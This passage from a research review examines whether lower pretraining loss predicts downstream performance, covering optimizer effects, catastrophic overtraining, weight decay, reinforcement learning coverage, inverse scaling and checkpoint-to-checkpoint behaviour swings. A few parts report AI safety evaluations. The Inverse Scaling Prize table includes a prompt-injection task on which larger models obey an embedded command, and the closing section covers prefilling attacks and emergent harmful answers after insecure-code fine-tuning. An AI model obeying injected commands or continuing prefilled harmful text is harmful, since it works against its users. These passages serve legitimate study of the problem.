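| Twice as much training | 54% | 62% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
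| Cosine learning-rate schedule | 60% | 59% | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| 70% mathematics in the data | 77% | 76% | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| Public dataset | 44% | 47% | 39.0% | 41.2% |

The average rises by 2 to 4 points in every row, but the change in GSM8K accuracy ranges from −1 to +15 points. With the cosine schedule (which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run), Nexus reduced the loss on GSM8K answers by 0.043 nats, more than the 0.032 in the main experiment, but accuracy fell by one point. The public dataset contains some benchmark training questions, which makes that row harder to interpret. All the GSM8K scores are whole numbers, possibly because the test used only about 100 questions. If so, a single score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. It is therefore best to treat the 15-point gain as the largest of several results, and a rise of about 3 points in the average as the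 typical effect.

It is less clear that closer minima are the cause. After pretraining, Chen and colleagues trained each model further on each test set until it reached a minimum, then measured how far the weights had moved. Nexus shortened this distance by only 0.2% for the OOD corpus and 2.7% for GSM8K, and slightly lengthened it for MBPP. Accuracy rose most on GSM8K, but gradient similarity between GSM8K and the pretraining data fell from 0.037 to 0.033.

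Flatness changed far more. After 50,000 steps of training a 1-billion-parameter model, the largest curvature in any direction was 8.3 with AdamW and 1.6 with Nexus. The theory assumes fixed curvature, so it can't separate the two explanations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how much each contributes.

There is better evidence that something in the Nexus procedure matters. As the step size in the copy increased from 0.01 to 0.10, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 40.2% with almost no change in pretraining loss. At 0.40, pretraining loss rose to 1.622 and accuracy fell to 37.7%. Feeding AdamW scaled gradients without the sequence of small steps did not produce a similar gain.

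Nexus does not yet work with Muon, a newer optimizer that reaches a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. No independent group appears to have replicated the results, and the largest model is small by current standards. The gain in average accuracy grew with model size, from 0.8 points at 130 million parameters to 3.2 in the main experiment, but results from one laboratory at five sizes are weak evidence that the trend would continue in larger models.

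### Whether a loss-to-loss plot would show the difference

These results seem to conflict with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that changing the optimiser settings hardly moved the loss-to-loss curve. But all the runs they analysed used AdamW, and they say that a different optimisation method could still produce different curves. As one candidate, they mention a method by Saunshi and colleagues that makes the network deeper during training and changes the relationship between perplexity and accuracy.

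The shift may also be too small to see. If tokens average 4.5 bytes, 0.012 nats per token is about 0.004 bits per byte, which is below the average gaps of up to 0.01 that Mayilvahanan and colleagues treated as negligible. If their range of 2 bits per byte took up 10 centimetres on a plot, the shift would be 0.2 millimetres, less than the width of a typical plotted point. The change in task loss may be too small to see as well. Nexus lowered the average task loss by 0.02 to 0.03 nats, whereas the paired Llama and Mamba models differed by up to 0.18.

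Both findings can be true, although this is an inference from the published numbers, and nobody seems to have tested Nexus models in the other group's set-up. Chen and colleagues plotted average task loss against pretraining loss for their own runs, over a much narrower range. The AdamW and Muon curves nearly coincided, and the Nexus curve was separate from them. If both findings are true, most of the change in transfer between ordinary models would come from the data, as the earlier experiments found, but two models that look identical on a plot covering a wide range of losses could differ by a few points in average accuracy.

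*Weight decay* is a common training setting that repeatedly shrinks the weights by a small amount. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in the strength of their weight decay. Models with lower pretraining loss usually performed better on downstream tasks. But in three of the five groups of models, some with a lower loss did worse than others with a higher one, so the weight decay that minimised the loss was not always the best for those tasks.

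Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a larger difference after fine-tuning. They pretrained small models (20 million to 150 million parameters) with either AdamW or an optimizer that seeks flat minima. When models had the same pretraining loss and were fine-tuned to the same standard on a new dataset, those pretrained with the flatness-seeking optimizer lost less of their original ability to predict text.

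## Longer pretraining and performance after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained "base" model on example conversations or worked solutions before people use it. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. Both stages change the weights, but the held-out loss on a scaling curve is measured before them. A lower loss is evidence of a better final model only if the improvement survives these changes.

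Longer pretraining often improves performance after fine-tuning. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) notes that lower perplexity often goes with better results after fine-tuning, for instance in machine translation. The best-known counterexample involves a small model with an unusually long pretraining run.

### OLMo-1B after instruction tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining on 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same data at several learning rates, which set the size of the weight changes. For each checkpoint, they kept the result that did best on the fine-tuning task.

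Springer and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, more pretraining kept improving a model on every task they tested. They then applied instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model follow instructions. After this, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on standard tests such as ARC, and overall it fell back to the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this catastrophic overtraining, meaning that beyond some point, more pretraining makes a model worse after a later modification. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for a drop of 2 to 3%, but the drop could not be predicted from the base model's scores.

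The effect depended on the kind of fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the same checkpoints to handle images, scores on image tasks kept rising with longer pretraining, but accuracy on some text tests fell.

The decline also depended on model size, since OLMo-7B showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens. That budget is about 3,000 tokens per parameter for OLMo-1B and 430 for OLMo-7B. If the onset of decline depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would start to decline at roughly 17 trillion tokens. Nobody knows whether it does, but Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, isn't far short of the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline.

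### How two opposing trends make a U

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run in which the learning rate fell during training, so later checkpoints differed from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in amount of data. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of C4, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

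"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" starts with the simplest modification, adding random noise to the weights, and measures perplexity on C4 before and after. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more the longer a model had trained, which the paper calls progressive sensitivity. Without the noise, perplexity kept falling as training continued.

Performance after the modification combines the two trends. An invented example, in nats, shows how they produce a U-shaped curve:

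| Pretraining tokens | Base loss | Rise from a small change | Loss after it | Rise from a change twice as large | Loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.80 | 0.02 | 3.82 | 0.08 | 3.88 |
| 16 billion | 3.65 | 0.03 | 3.68 | 0.12 | 3.77 |
| 32 billion | 3.55 | 0.05 | 3.60 | 0.20 | **3.75** |
| 64 billion | 3.49 | 0.08 | **3.57** | 0.32 | 3.81 |
| 128 billion | 3.46 | 0.12 | 3.58 | 0.48 | 3.94 |

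Early in training, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so the loss after the change falls. Later, the model improves more slowly while its sensitivity keeps growing, and the loss after the change starts to rise. Doubling the size of the change roughly quadruples the loss it adds (by the same approximation that links flatness to noise), so the rise starts earlier. In the real experiments, too, the rise started after fewer tokens when more noise was added.

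Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern, and perplexity began to rise after less pretraining when the rate was higher. Developers tune the rate in practice, and a lower one might protect a long-trained model, though the model might also learn the new task less well. Springer and colleagues therefore repeated the test on six datasets, each time choosing the rate that worked best on the new task. With enough pretraining, perplexity on C4, which reflects what the model already knew, still got worse for four of the six datasets, and perplexity on the new task got worse for two.

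"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" also proves a version of the result for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, because the weights in each layer multiply the noise in the other. Random noise of size γ in the weights then adds a further 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the network's width. When the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning them makes the noisy network worse. For fine-tuning, the proof assumes that the new task differs enough from the old one and that there is no penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. A linear network is much simpler than a transformer, so the proof explains how overtraining can happen but can't be used to predict when it will happen in a language model.

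*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also reports that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning more sensitive to small disturbances, both in OLMo and in a set of BERT models. Watts and colleagues, who include Springer, saw overtraining again in models with 60 million parameters. On three of five fine-tuning datasets, models pretrained with AdamW became more fragile as their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43. Models pretrained with a flatness-seeking optimizer did not become more fragile within the budgets tested.

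### Learning rates in both stages

It is less certain that the number of tokens is the cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), two models trained with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only near the end. They added noise to the weights of successive checkpoints and measured how much the predictions changed. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, then climbed steeply once the rate started to fall. When they fine-tuned the SmolLM3 checkpoints, the decline in general abilities jumped at the same point.

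Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate drives overtraining, rather than the number of tokens alone. Their evidence is mostly a match in timing, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. Their explanation also has to account for the small models in the 2025 experiments, which all finished at a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with longer training. Longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, so both findings could be true, but neither experiment separates the effect of those steps from the effect of the extra data.

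Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters at different learning rates and compared the runs at points where they had the same training loss on the new data. The runs with low learning rates had kept more of their general abilities. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports two other ways to reduce the damage from fine-tuning in OLMo-1B: mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data and moving gradually from the pretraining objective to the fine-tuning objective. Catastrophic overtraining therefore depends on both the base model and the fine-tuning procedure, and a test that uses one default procedure may exaggerate it.

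In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested how lowering the learning rate during pretraining affects performance after fine-tuning. They compared a constant schedule with several that lower the rate, and searched a wide range of fine-tuning rates for every base model. The table shows the difference between the constant schedule and the best of the others on each measure, with average benchmark scores in points.

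| Model and pretraining | Validation loss | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2.5 trillion tokens in two stages | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant schedule has a higher loss but a better final score in every row. The gains in score are small, and 0.3 points on its own would mean little. The loss differences are large, though, so a developer who chose between schedules by validation loss would confidently pick the wrong one. The experiment shows that a developer can lower the loss without improving the fine-tuned model. It doesn't show that longer pretraining is harmful, because it doesn't compare a long run with a short one under the same schedule.

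### The weight-decay study

Weight decay provides a second example. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compares the strength that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the one that gave the best average score after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets. "Plasticity" is the ability to learn new tasks in further training.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
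|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the usual default weight decay of 0.1 gave the best result on the usual measure, pretraining loss, which was 2.609 with 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. But the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Stronger weight decay in pretraining also did better when the experimenters varied the pretraining learning rate, and the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning.

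A weight decay of 10 badly damaged pretraining, so stronger decay is not always better. In the largest model, the two choices were the same. Each group contained at most ten models. According to the paper, the benefit of a much lower loss may also outweigh that of plasticity in very large or heavily overtrained models. Loss is still useful for rejecting poor settings, but much less reliable for choosing among good ones.

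### Results after reinforcement learning

The case for pretraining loss is stronger when the next stage is reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess, where they could repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models on the moves of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

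Shen and colleagues found that loss on held-out games almost perfectly predicted how models ranked on puzzles after reinforcement learning. The absolute rank correlation was 0.93 after a small amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after a large amount. Loss was a weaker predictor of puzzle scores before reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster as reinforcement learning compute increased.

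They found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, using 14 checkpoints from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. All 14 came from one main run, so anything else that improved steadily during that run would have predicted the results too. The result is still good evidence that loss predicts later performance in ordinary training on fixed data. It doesn't test overtraining, because the last checkpoint had seen only 200 tokens per parameter, far below the 2,500 or so at which OLMo-1B began to decline.

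Loss and model size predict less reliably how much reinforcement learning will help when the pretraining data change. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. After only 4 billion pretraining tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from such early checkpoints failed. On the harder MATH problems, a 4-billion-parameter model started and finished higher but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain.

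Bansal and colleagues also measured performance on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. Fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Their model was trained on only 50 tokens per parameter, so it is still unclear whether this holds for heavily overtrained models. If it does, much of the damage seen in OLMo-1B may be specific to fine-tuning on fixed examples.

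A model's score after fine-tuning can also be a poor guide to its score after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), more passes through the same fine-tuning data sometimes raised the score after fine-tuning but lowered it after reinforcement learning. With more fine-tuning examples, Mistral models scored higher at both stages, while Qwen3 models scored substantially higher after fine-tuning but no higher after reinforcement learning.

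One reason may be that reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this idea into a measure called the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the data, π is the true probability of that answer and π̂ is the model's. The measure is the share of cases in which the model gives the answer a probability at least N times too low. A low share means good coverage, which is provably necessary and sufficient for success when a model makes about N attempts and a checker picks the best.

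Suppose that each prompt has exactly one right answer. Model A always gives it a probability of 1 in 20. Model B gives it 1 in 2 on 90% of prompts and one in a million on the rest. B has a lower average loss per answer (2.0 nats, against 3.0 for A) and is far better on a single attempt. But with 100 attempts, A solves over 99% of the prompts and B only 90%. For N = 100, the coverage profile is 0 for A and 10% for B. On that 10% of prompts, reinforcement learning would find almost no right answers from B to reward.

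In an artificial task about finding paths in graphs, the same paper found that coverage could get worse during training even as the model's probabilities kept getting closer to the true ones. Measuring coverage requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows for natural text. Pass-at-k is a practical substitute, since it needs only k attempts at each problem and a way to check them. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, base models with a higher pass-at-k generally also had a higher pass-at-k after reinforcement learning. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper on training robots, cites evidence that pass-at-k with a large k can predict the final result better than the fine-tuned score does.

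### What to measure in a base model

The most direct measure is the score after adaptation. Every base model should get the same fine-tuning data and the same search over learning rates, with the rate chosen for each model on validation data, because a single rate would favour the models it happened to suit. If reinforcement learning will follow, the test has to include it or at least measure pass-at-k.

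A second measurement should cover the abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues fine-tune each base model with many settings and plot the loss on the new data against the loss on pretraining text. The best points form a frontier, which shows how much a model must forget to reach a given loss on the new data. Unless models are compared at the same loss on the new data, a model that learned little from fine-tuning could seem better at keeping its earlier abilities.

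They made the same comparison with OLMo-2-1B, a newer model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, by training it on 50 billion more with either the standard optimizer or the flatness-seeking one. The flatness-seeking version had a slightly lower average benchmark score, 42.9 against 43.2. After both versions had learned a set of maths problems equally well, the flatness-seeking one had lost 31% less of its earlier performance than the standard one. The advantage was similar for an instruction-tuning dataset but did not appear for a dataset about music.

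Sensitivity to weight changes is easier to measure because it needs no new task. Researchers can add random noise to the weights, or store each weight in only 4 bits, as developers often do to save memory, and see how far performance falls. In the same experiment, the flatness-seeking version lost 40% less benchmark performance when stored in 4 bits. Random noise only roughly approximates fine-tuning, which moves the weights in particular directions. The amount of noise also needs care because strong weight decay leaves a model with smaller weights. A fixed amount of noise then disturbs them proportionally more and could make an adaptable model look fragile.

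## Tests that set a familiar pattern against the correct answer

A model can answer a test question correctly for the wrong reason. If nearly every film review that contains the word "wonderful" is positive, a model can label most of those reviews correctly by reacting to that word, without working out what the reviewer thought. This kind of shallow pattern is called a shortcut. It usually gives the right answer but fails on examples that don't follow the pattern. Shortcuts also help a model predict text, so learning more of them can lower held-out loss, as can learning the task.

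Researchers can tell the two apart with conflict items, questions on which the shortcut and the task lead to different answers. In this invented example, every question has two answer options:

| Model | Follows the shortcut | Does the task | Guesses | Score on ordinary items | Score on conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Medium | 60% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 20% |
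| Large | 20% | 70% | 10% | 95% | 75% |

A model can answer ordinary items correctly either by using the shortcut or by doing the task, so scores rise with every increase in model size. The shortcut always gives the wrong answer on conflict items, so the medium model, which has learned the shortcut but not the task, does worse on them than the small one.

A score far below 50% is strong evidence of a shortcut, because guessing would not produce it over many items. A score near 50% is ambiguous, since the model could be guessing, or it could be using the shortcut on about half the items and doing the task on the rest.

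### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as models get larger and their loss falls. Lourie and colleagues found some tasks like this among existing benchmarks. The organisers of an earlier public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, set out to collect them. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest's rules and results.

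Each entrant submitted at least 300 test items, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot showing that larger GPT-3 models did worse on it. The organisers then ran the items on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of the winning items, because otherwise an entrant could win with easy true-or-false questions whose labels were reversed. People agreed with the labels on 98 to 100% of the sampled items.

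The contest attracted 99 submissions, and 11 won a third prize of $5,000. The organisers awarded no second prize ($20,000) and no grand prize ($100,000), mainly because no task demonstrated serious real-world consequences convincingly enough. They sorted the winners by what they thought caused the decline:

| Task | Correct answer | Tempting answer | Supposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence with its typing error | Correct the error | Strong prior |
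| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different, specified word | Give the famous ending | Strong prior |
| Redefine | Give 4 as the first digit of π, after the prompt redefines π as 462 | 3 | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalise a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command | Strong prior |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument: if P then Q; not Q; so not P | Reject it, as people often do | Unwanted imitation |
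| Pattern Match Suppression | Break an alternating pattern, as instructed | Continue the pattern | Distractor task |
| NeQA | "A beagle is not a type of": pigeon | Dog | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to two significant digits | Round to two decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the new piece of information | Choose the one that repeats the description | Distractor task |
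| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome | Misleading examples |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve the equation | Copy the most recent answer | Misleading examples |

A strong prior is a sequence or meaning that the model has learned so well from its training text that it overrides the prompt. In unwanted imitation, the model reproduces mistakes that people make in that text. A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. In the last group, the prompt's examples have correct answers that also happen to fit a simpler rule.

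A Hindsight Neglect prompt, for instance, starts with ten solved examples. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses $900, and the prompt gives "N" as the answer to whether he made the right decision. In all ten examples, the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so a model could answer all ten correctly from the outcome alone.

The two rules give different answers to the final question. David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet's expected value is 0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70, so the decision was wrong even though he won. Small models guessed on such questions. Models trained with roughly 10²² arithmetic operations or more began to score below 50%, which suggests that they had learned to judge a decision by its outcome.

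The evidence for the causes is weaker than the evidence for the trends. McKenzie and colleagues assigned causes by examining the items and the curves, without an experiment to separate the causes. Some items could also fit two causes. For example, continuing an alternating pattern could be a distractor task or a strong prior.

The Modus Tollens task has a more basic flaw. The correct answer to every item is "Yes", so a model that slightly favours "No" after this kind of prompt gets every item wrong. Accuracy was typically near 100% for small models and near 0% for large ones. This drop may reflect a change in that preference and be little evidence about the models' logical ability.

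Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help. On Resisting Correction, performance fell more steeply with size in two model families that had this training. On Prompt Injection, loss first improved with size as models learned to copy the sentence, then got worse as they began to obey the command inside it.

The contest shows that models with lower loss can perform worse on some tasks. For most winning tasks, performance declined in most of the model families. The results can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because entrants searched for such tasks and the organisers rewarded only those who found them.

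### Larger models and one solved example

Not all of these trends continued in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance on six tasks fell and then rose, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. Performance on Repetitive Algebra improved throughout. It got steadily worse on only four tasks: Redefine, Prompt Injection, Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown.

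Wei and colleagues extend the distractor-task explanation to all eleven tasks. They suggest that small models can do neither the distractor nor the real task, medium models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task, as in the invented table above. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

The researchers then put one solved item in front of each question. On three of the four tasks where accuracy had declined with model size, it now fell and then rose as models grew. On Redefine, it became flat. Models with at least 8 billion parameters were more accurate on most tasks when they were shown an example with written-out reasoning and asked to write out their own. On Modus Tollens, accuracy was nearly perfect at every size.

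Adding one solved item to the prompt removed the steady declines, but it did not make the largest model clearly the best. The 540-billion-parameter model was still worse than the 1-billion-parameter model, or not much better, on six of the ten tasks with U-shaped or flat curves. McKenzie and colleagues make a similar objection to the original count, pointing out that the larger PaLM models still score below the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, even though the curves turn upwards at the end.

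GPT-4 later scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect and did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, but it scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. Scores that fall across the tested models, or that have just begun to rise, are therefore poor evidence of how the next model will do.

The solved example also changes what the test measures, because it shows the model that the tempting answer is wrong. A correct answer afterwards is evidence that the model can do the task once the task is clear. Without the example, the test measures which rule the model applies by default. The default matters in practice because, as Wei and colleagues point out, most users ask questions without solved examples.

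### Inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks

Something similar may also happen on tests that nobody designed to produce it. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 questions from five standard benchmarks. Models with at most 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion on 115 of the questions (7.7%), while the larger models did better on 715.

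Hakim suspected that the large models made mistakes because their answers were too long. To test this, he gave the 115 questions to three small and four large models again, with and without an instruction to answer briefly (in under 50 words for maths problems and under 10 for reading questions). The last two columns show the small models' lead in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions that favoured small models | Lead with the usual prompt | Lead with short answers |
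|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11.3% | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9.7% | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 9.3% | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| GSM8K | 4.3% | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU (science and technology) | 3.9% | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| All five | 7.7% | 44.2 | 14.8 |

Prompting for short answers raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' accuracy by 3.1 points. On GSM8K and MMLU, the large models overtook the small ones. Hakim concludes that the large models already had the ability and that the usual prompt hid it.

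That is plausible, but the selection of questions exaggerates the effect, because Hakim picked ones that large models had failed with the usual prompt. The models always chose their most probable next token, so the same prompt would produce the same failures, but almost any change to it would turn some of them into successes. A differently worded prompt with no length limit would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity. The two reversals also rest on at most 13 and 11 questions. The study chose its large models partly because they were prone to this problem, which is another reason Hakim describes the reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

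*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different sizes within four families of models that handle both images and text, using categories of benchmark questions. The smaller model had a net advantage of at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). This was less common between the smallest and largest models of a family, occurring in 9 of 666 comparisons (1.4%).

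Saxena and colleagues also used the same data to select their cases and to measure them, and they warn that the significance tests are only exploratory. When they asked the models to reason step by step, about a quarter of the cases remained. Even those may not be effects of size, because models in one family can also differ in training data and design.

Larger models do better on most ordinary questions, but both studies support a modest exception to this trend. The exceptions often depend on the prompt, and they don't necessarily involve a shortcut. Ordinary questions don't set one rule against another, so a wrong answer doesn't show which rule the model used.

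### Sudden changes during training

Researchers can also use conflict items to test a single model as it trains. McKenzie and colleagues tried this with 15 checkpoints of each Anthropic model. On the Modus Tollens task, performance reversed several times at every model size. But most checkpoints had been trained on twice as many tokens as the one before, so a brief change late in training could easily have fallen between two checkpoints.

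In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked much more closely, using public checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). All four models trained for 9 to 90 times as long as the Chinchilla formula recommends. The checkpoints came only from the main phase of pretraining, when the data arrived in random order, so no planned change of data could explain a sudden change in behaviour.

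Their six tests set the correct answer against several kinds of shortcut:

| Test | What the prompt shows first | Question | Shortcut | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped Answer | Film reviews with the labels swapped | A positive review | Positive | Negative |
| Repetitive Answer | Equations whose solution is always 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive Answer | Sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
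| Truthy Answer | Claims that are obviously true or false | Does a day on Mercury last longer than its year? | No | Yes |
| Intuitive Answer | Nothing | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Multi-hop Persona | About 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure | Who is your doctor? | None specified | The figure's doctor |

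The example of Successive Answer is shortened. In the full version, the prompt contains 32 sums whose answers count up from 1, so the shortcut for the next one is 33. On this test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model changed as follows:

| Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion | 81.7% |

Each interval is less than 1% of the training up to that point. The pretraining loss and the scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable throughout. Wen and colleagues found similar swings, which they call mode-hopping, on the other tests and in the Apertus models.

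The effects of fine-tuning also varied from one checkpoint to the next. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This training made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

Reizinger and colleagues used a special training objective to make models with the same loss behave differently on unusual prompts. In OLMo 3, ordinary training produced large differences in behaviour with no visible change in the loss.

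### Simpler explanations for the swings

Wen and colleagues first tested whether all evaluations of these checkpoints might be noisy. They ran ten ordinary datasets, including sentiment, topics, maths problems and general knowledge, with prompts that also contained solved examples but set no trap, and the scores were stable. They also had a language model write two paraphrased versions of two sets of film reviews. The same checkpoints tended to do well or badly on every version, which would not happen if the differences between them were random error.

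Sampling error can't explain the change from 81% to 0% either. With 494 test items, the standard error at 81% would be about 2 points if the items were independent. But they all use the same pattern, so they are not fully independent, and a modest change in how strongly a model follows that pattern could change most of the answers at once, as with the yes-or-no leaning in Modus Tollens.

Accuracy can exaggerate a shift between the correct answer and the shortcut. Suppose the correct answer is 2.7 times as probable as the shortcut on every item, and no other answer has any probability. The correct answer then has a probability of 73%, and accuracy is 100%. If the ratio is reversed, that probability falls only to 27%, but accuracy falls to 0%. This is a version of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that all-or-nothing scoring can create apparent jumps.

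Wen and colleagues therefore plotted the difference between the two probabilities. The swings remained, so they don't come only from scoring the top answer. But the model may not be switching completely from one method to another, because the probabilities can also change quickly when the balance between the two answers shifts moderately. Plotting the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities would better show how abrupt the change is.

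Another possibility is that the weights fluctuate during training, as they often do when the steps are large. Wen and colleagues took a checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model and trained it for one more step, using several batch sizes and learning rates. The answers hardly changed, which rules out the possibility that the model is so unstable that a single batch can change its answers. The test is weaker evidence about changes over many steps. Neighbouring results in the table above are 20 billion tokens apart, which would be 2,000 steps even at 10 million tokens per step.

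Averaging checkpoints tests for that slower movement. If the weights were moving from side to side around a good solution, their average should be close to it. Wen and colleagues averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints on the oscillating curves for Successive Answer. The swings became smaller but did not disappear, so side-to-side movement may partly explain them.

Wen and colleagues think that general methods compete for the model's limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which prevail. To test the role of the data, they continued training a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint on three selections from its own corpus. With randomly chosen data, performance on the counting test kept swinging. The model settled on the shortcut with data that had been associated with shortcut answers in the original run, and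 on the correct answer with data that had been associated with correct answers.

This is good evidence that the data affect the swings, although it comes from one test that also guided the selection. It doesn't establish competition for capacity. An earlier web version of *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes the modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits", but scores on conflict items can't show what circuits a model contains. (Wen and colleagues also tried to predict the scores from activations and gradients, with mixed results.)

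### The checkpoints at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens

A developer could ignore the tests if they measured only an odd response to unusual prompts, so Wen and colleagues asked whether the results predict anything about the model after further training. They chose two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, one that did consistently well on the tests and one that did consistently badly, and gave both the same further training.

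| Test after further training | 4.5 trillion tokens (good on the conflict items) | 4.9 trillion tokens (bad on the conflict items) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA science questions, after training on maths | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| Resistance to prefilling attacks, after general training | 53% | 21% |

In a prefilling attack, someone writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model, which then continues it. The general training contained 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 about safety, so this test measures whether the effect of the safety examples lasts beyond the first few words of a reply.

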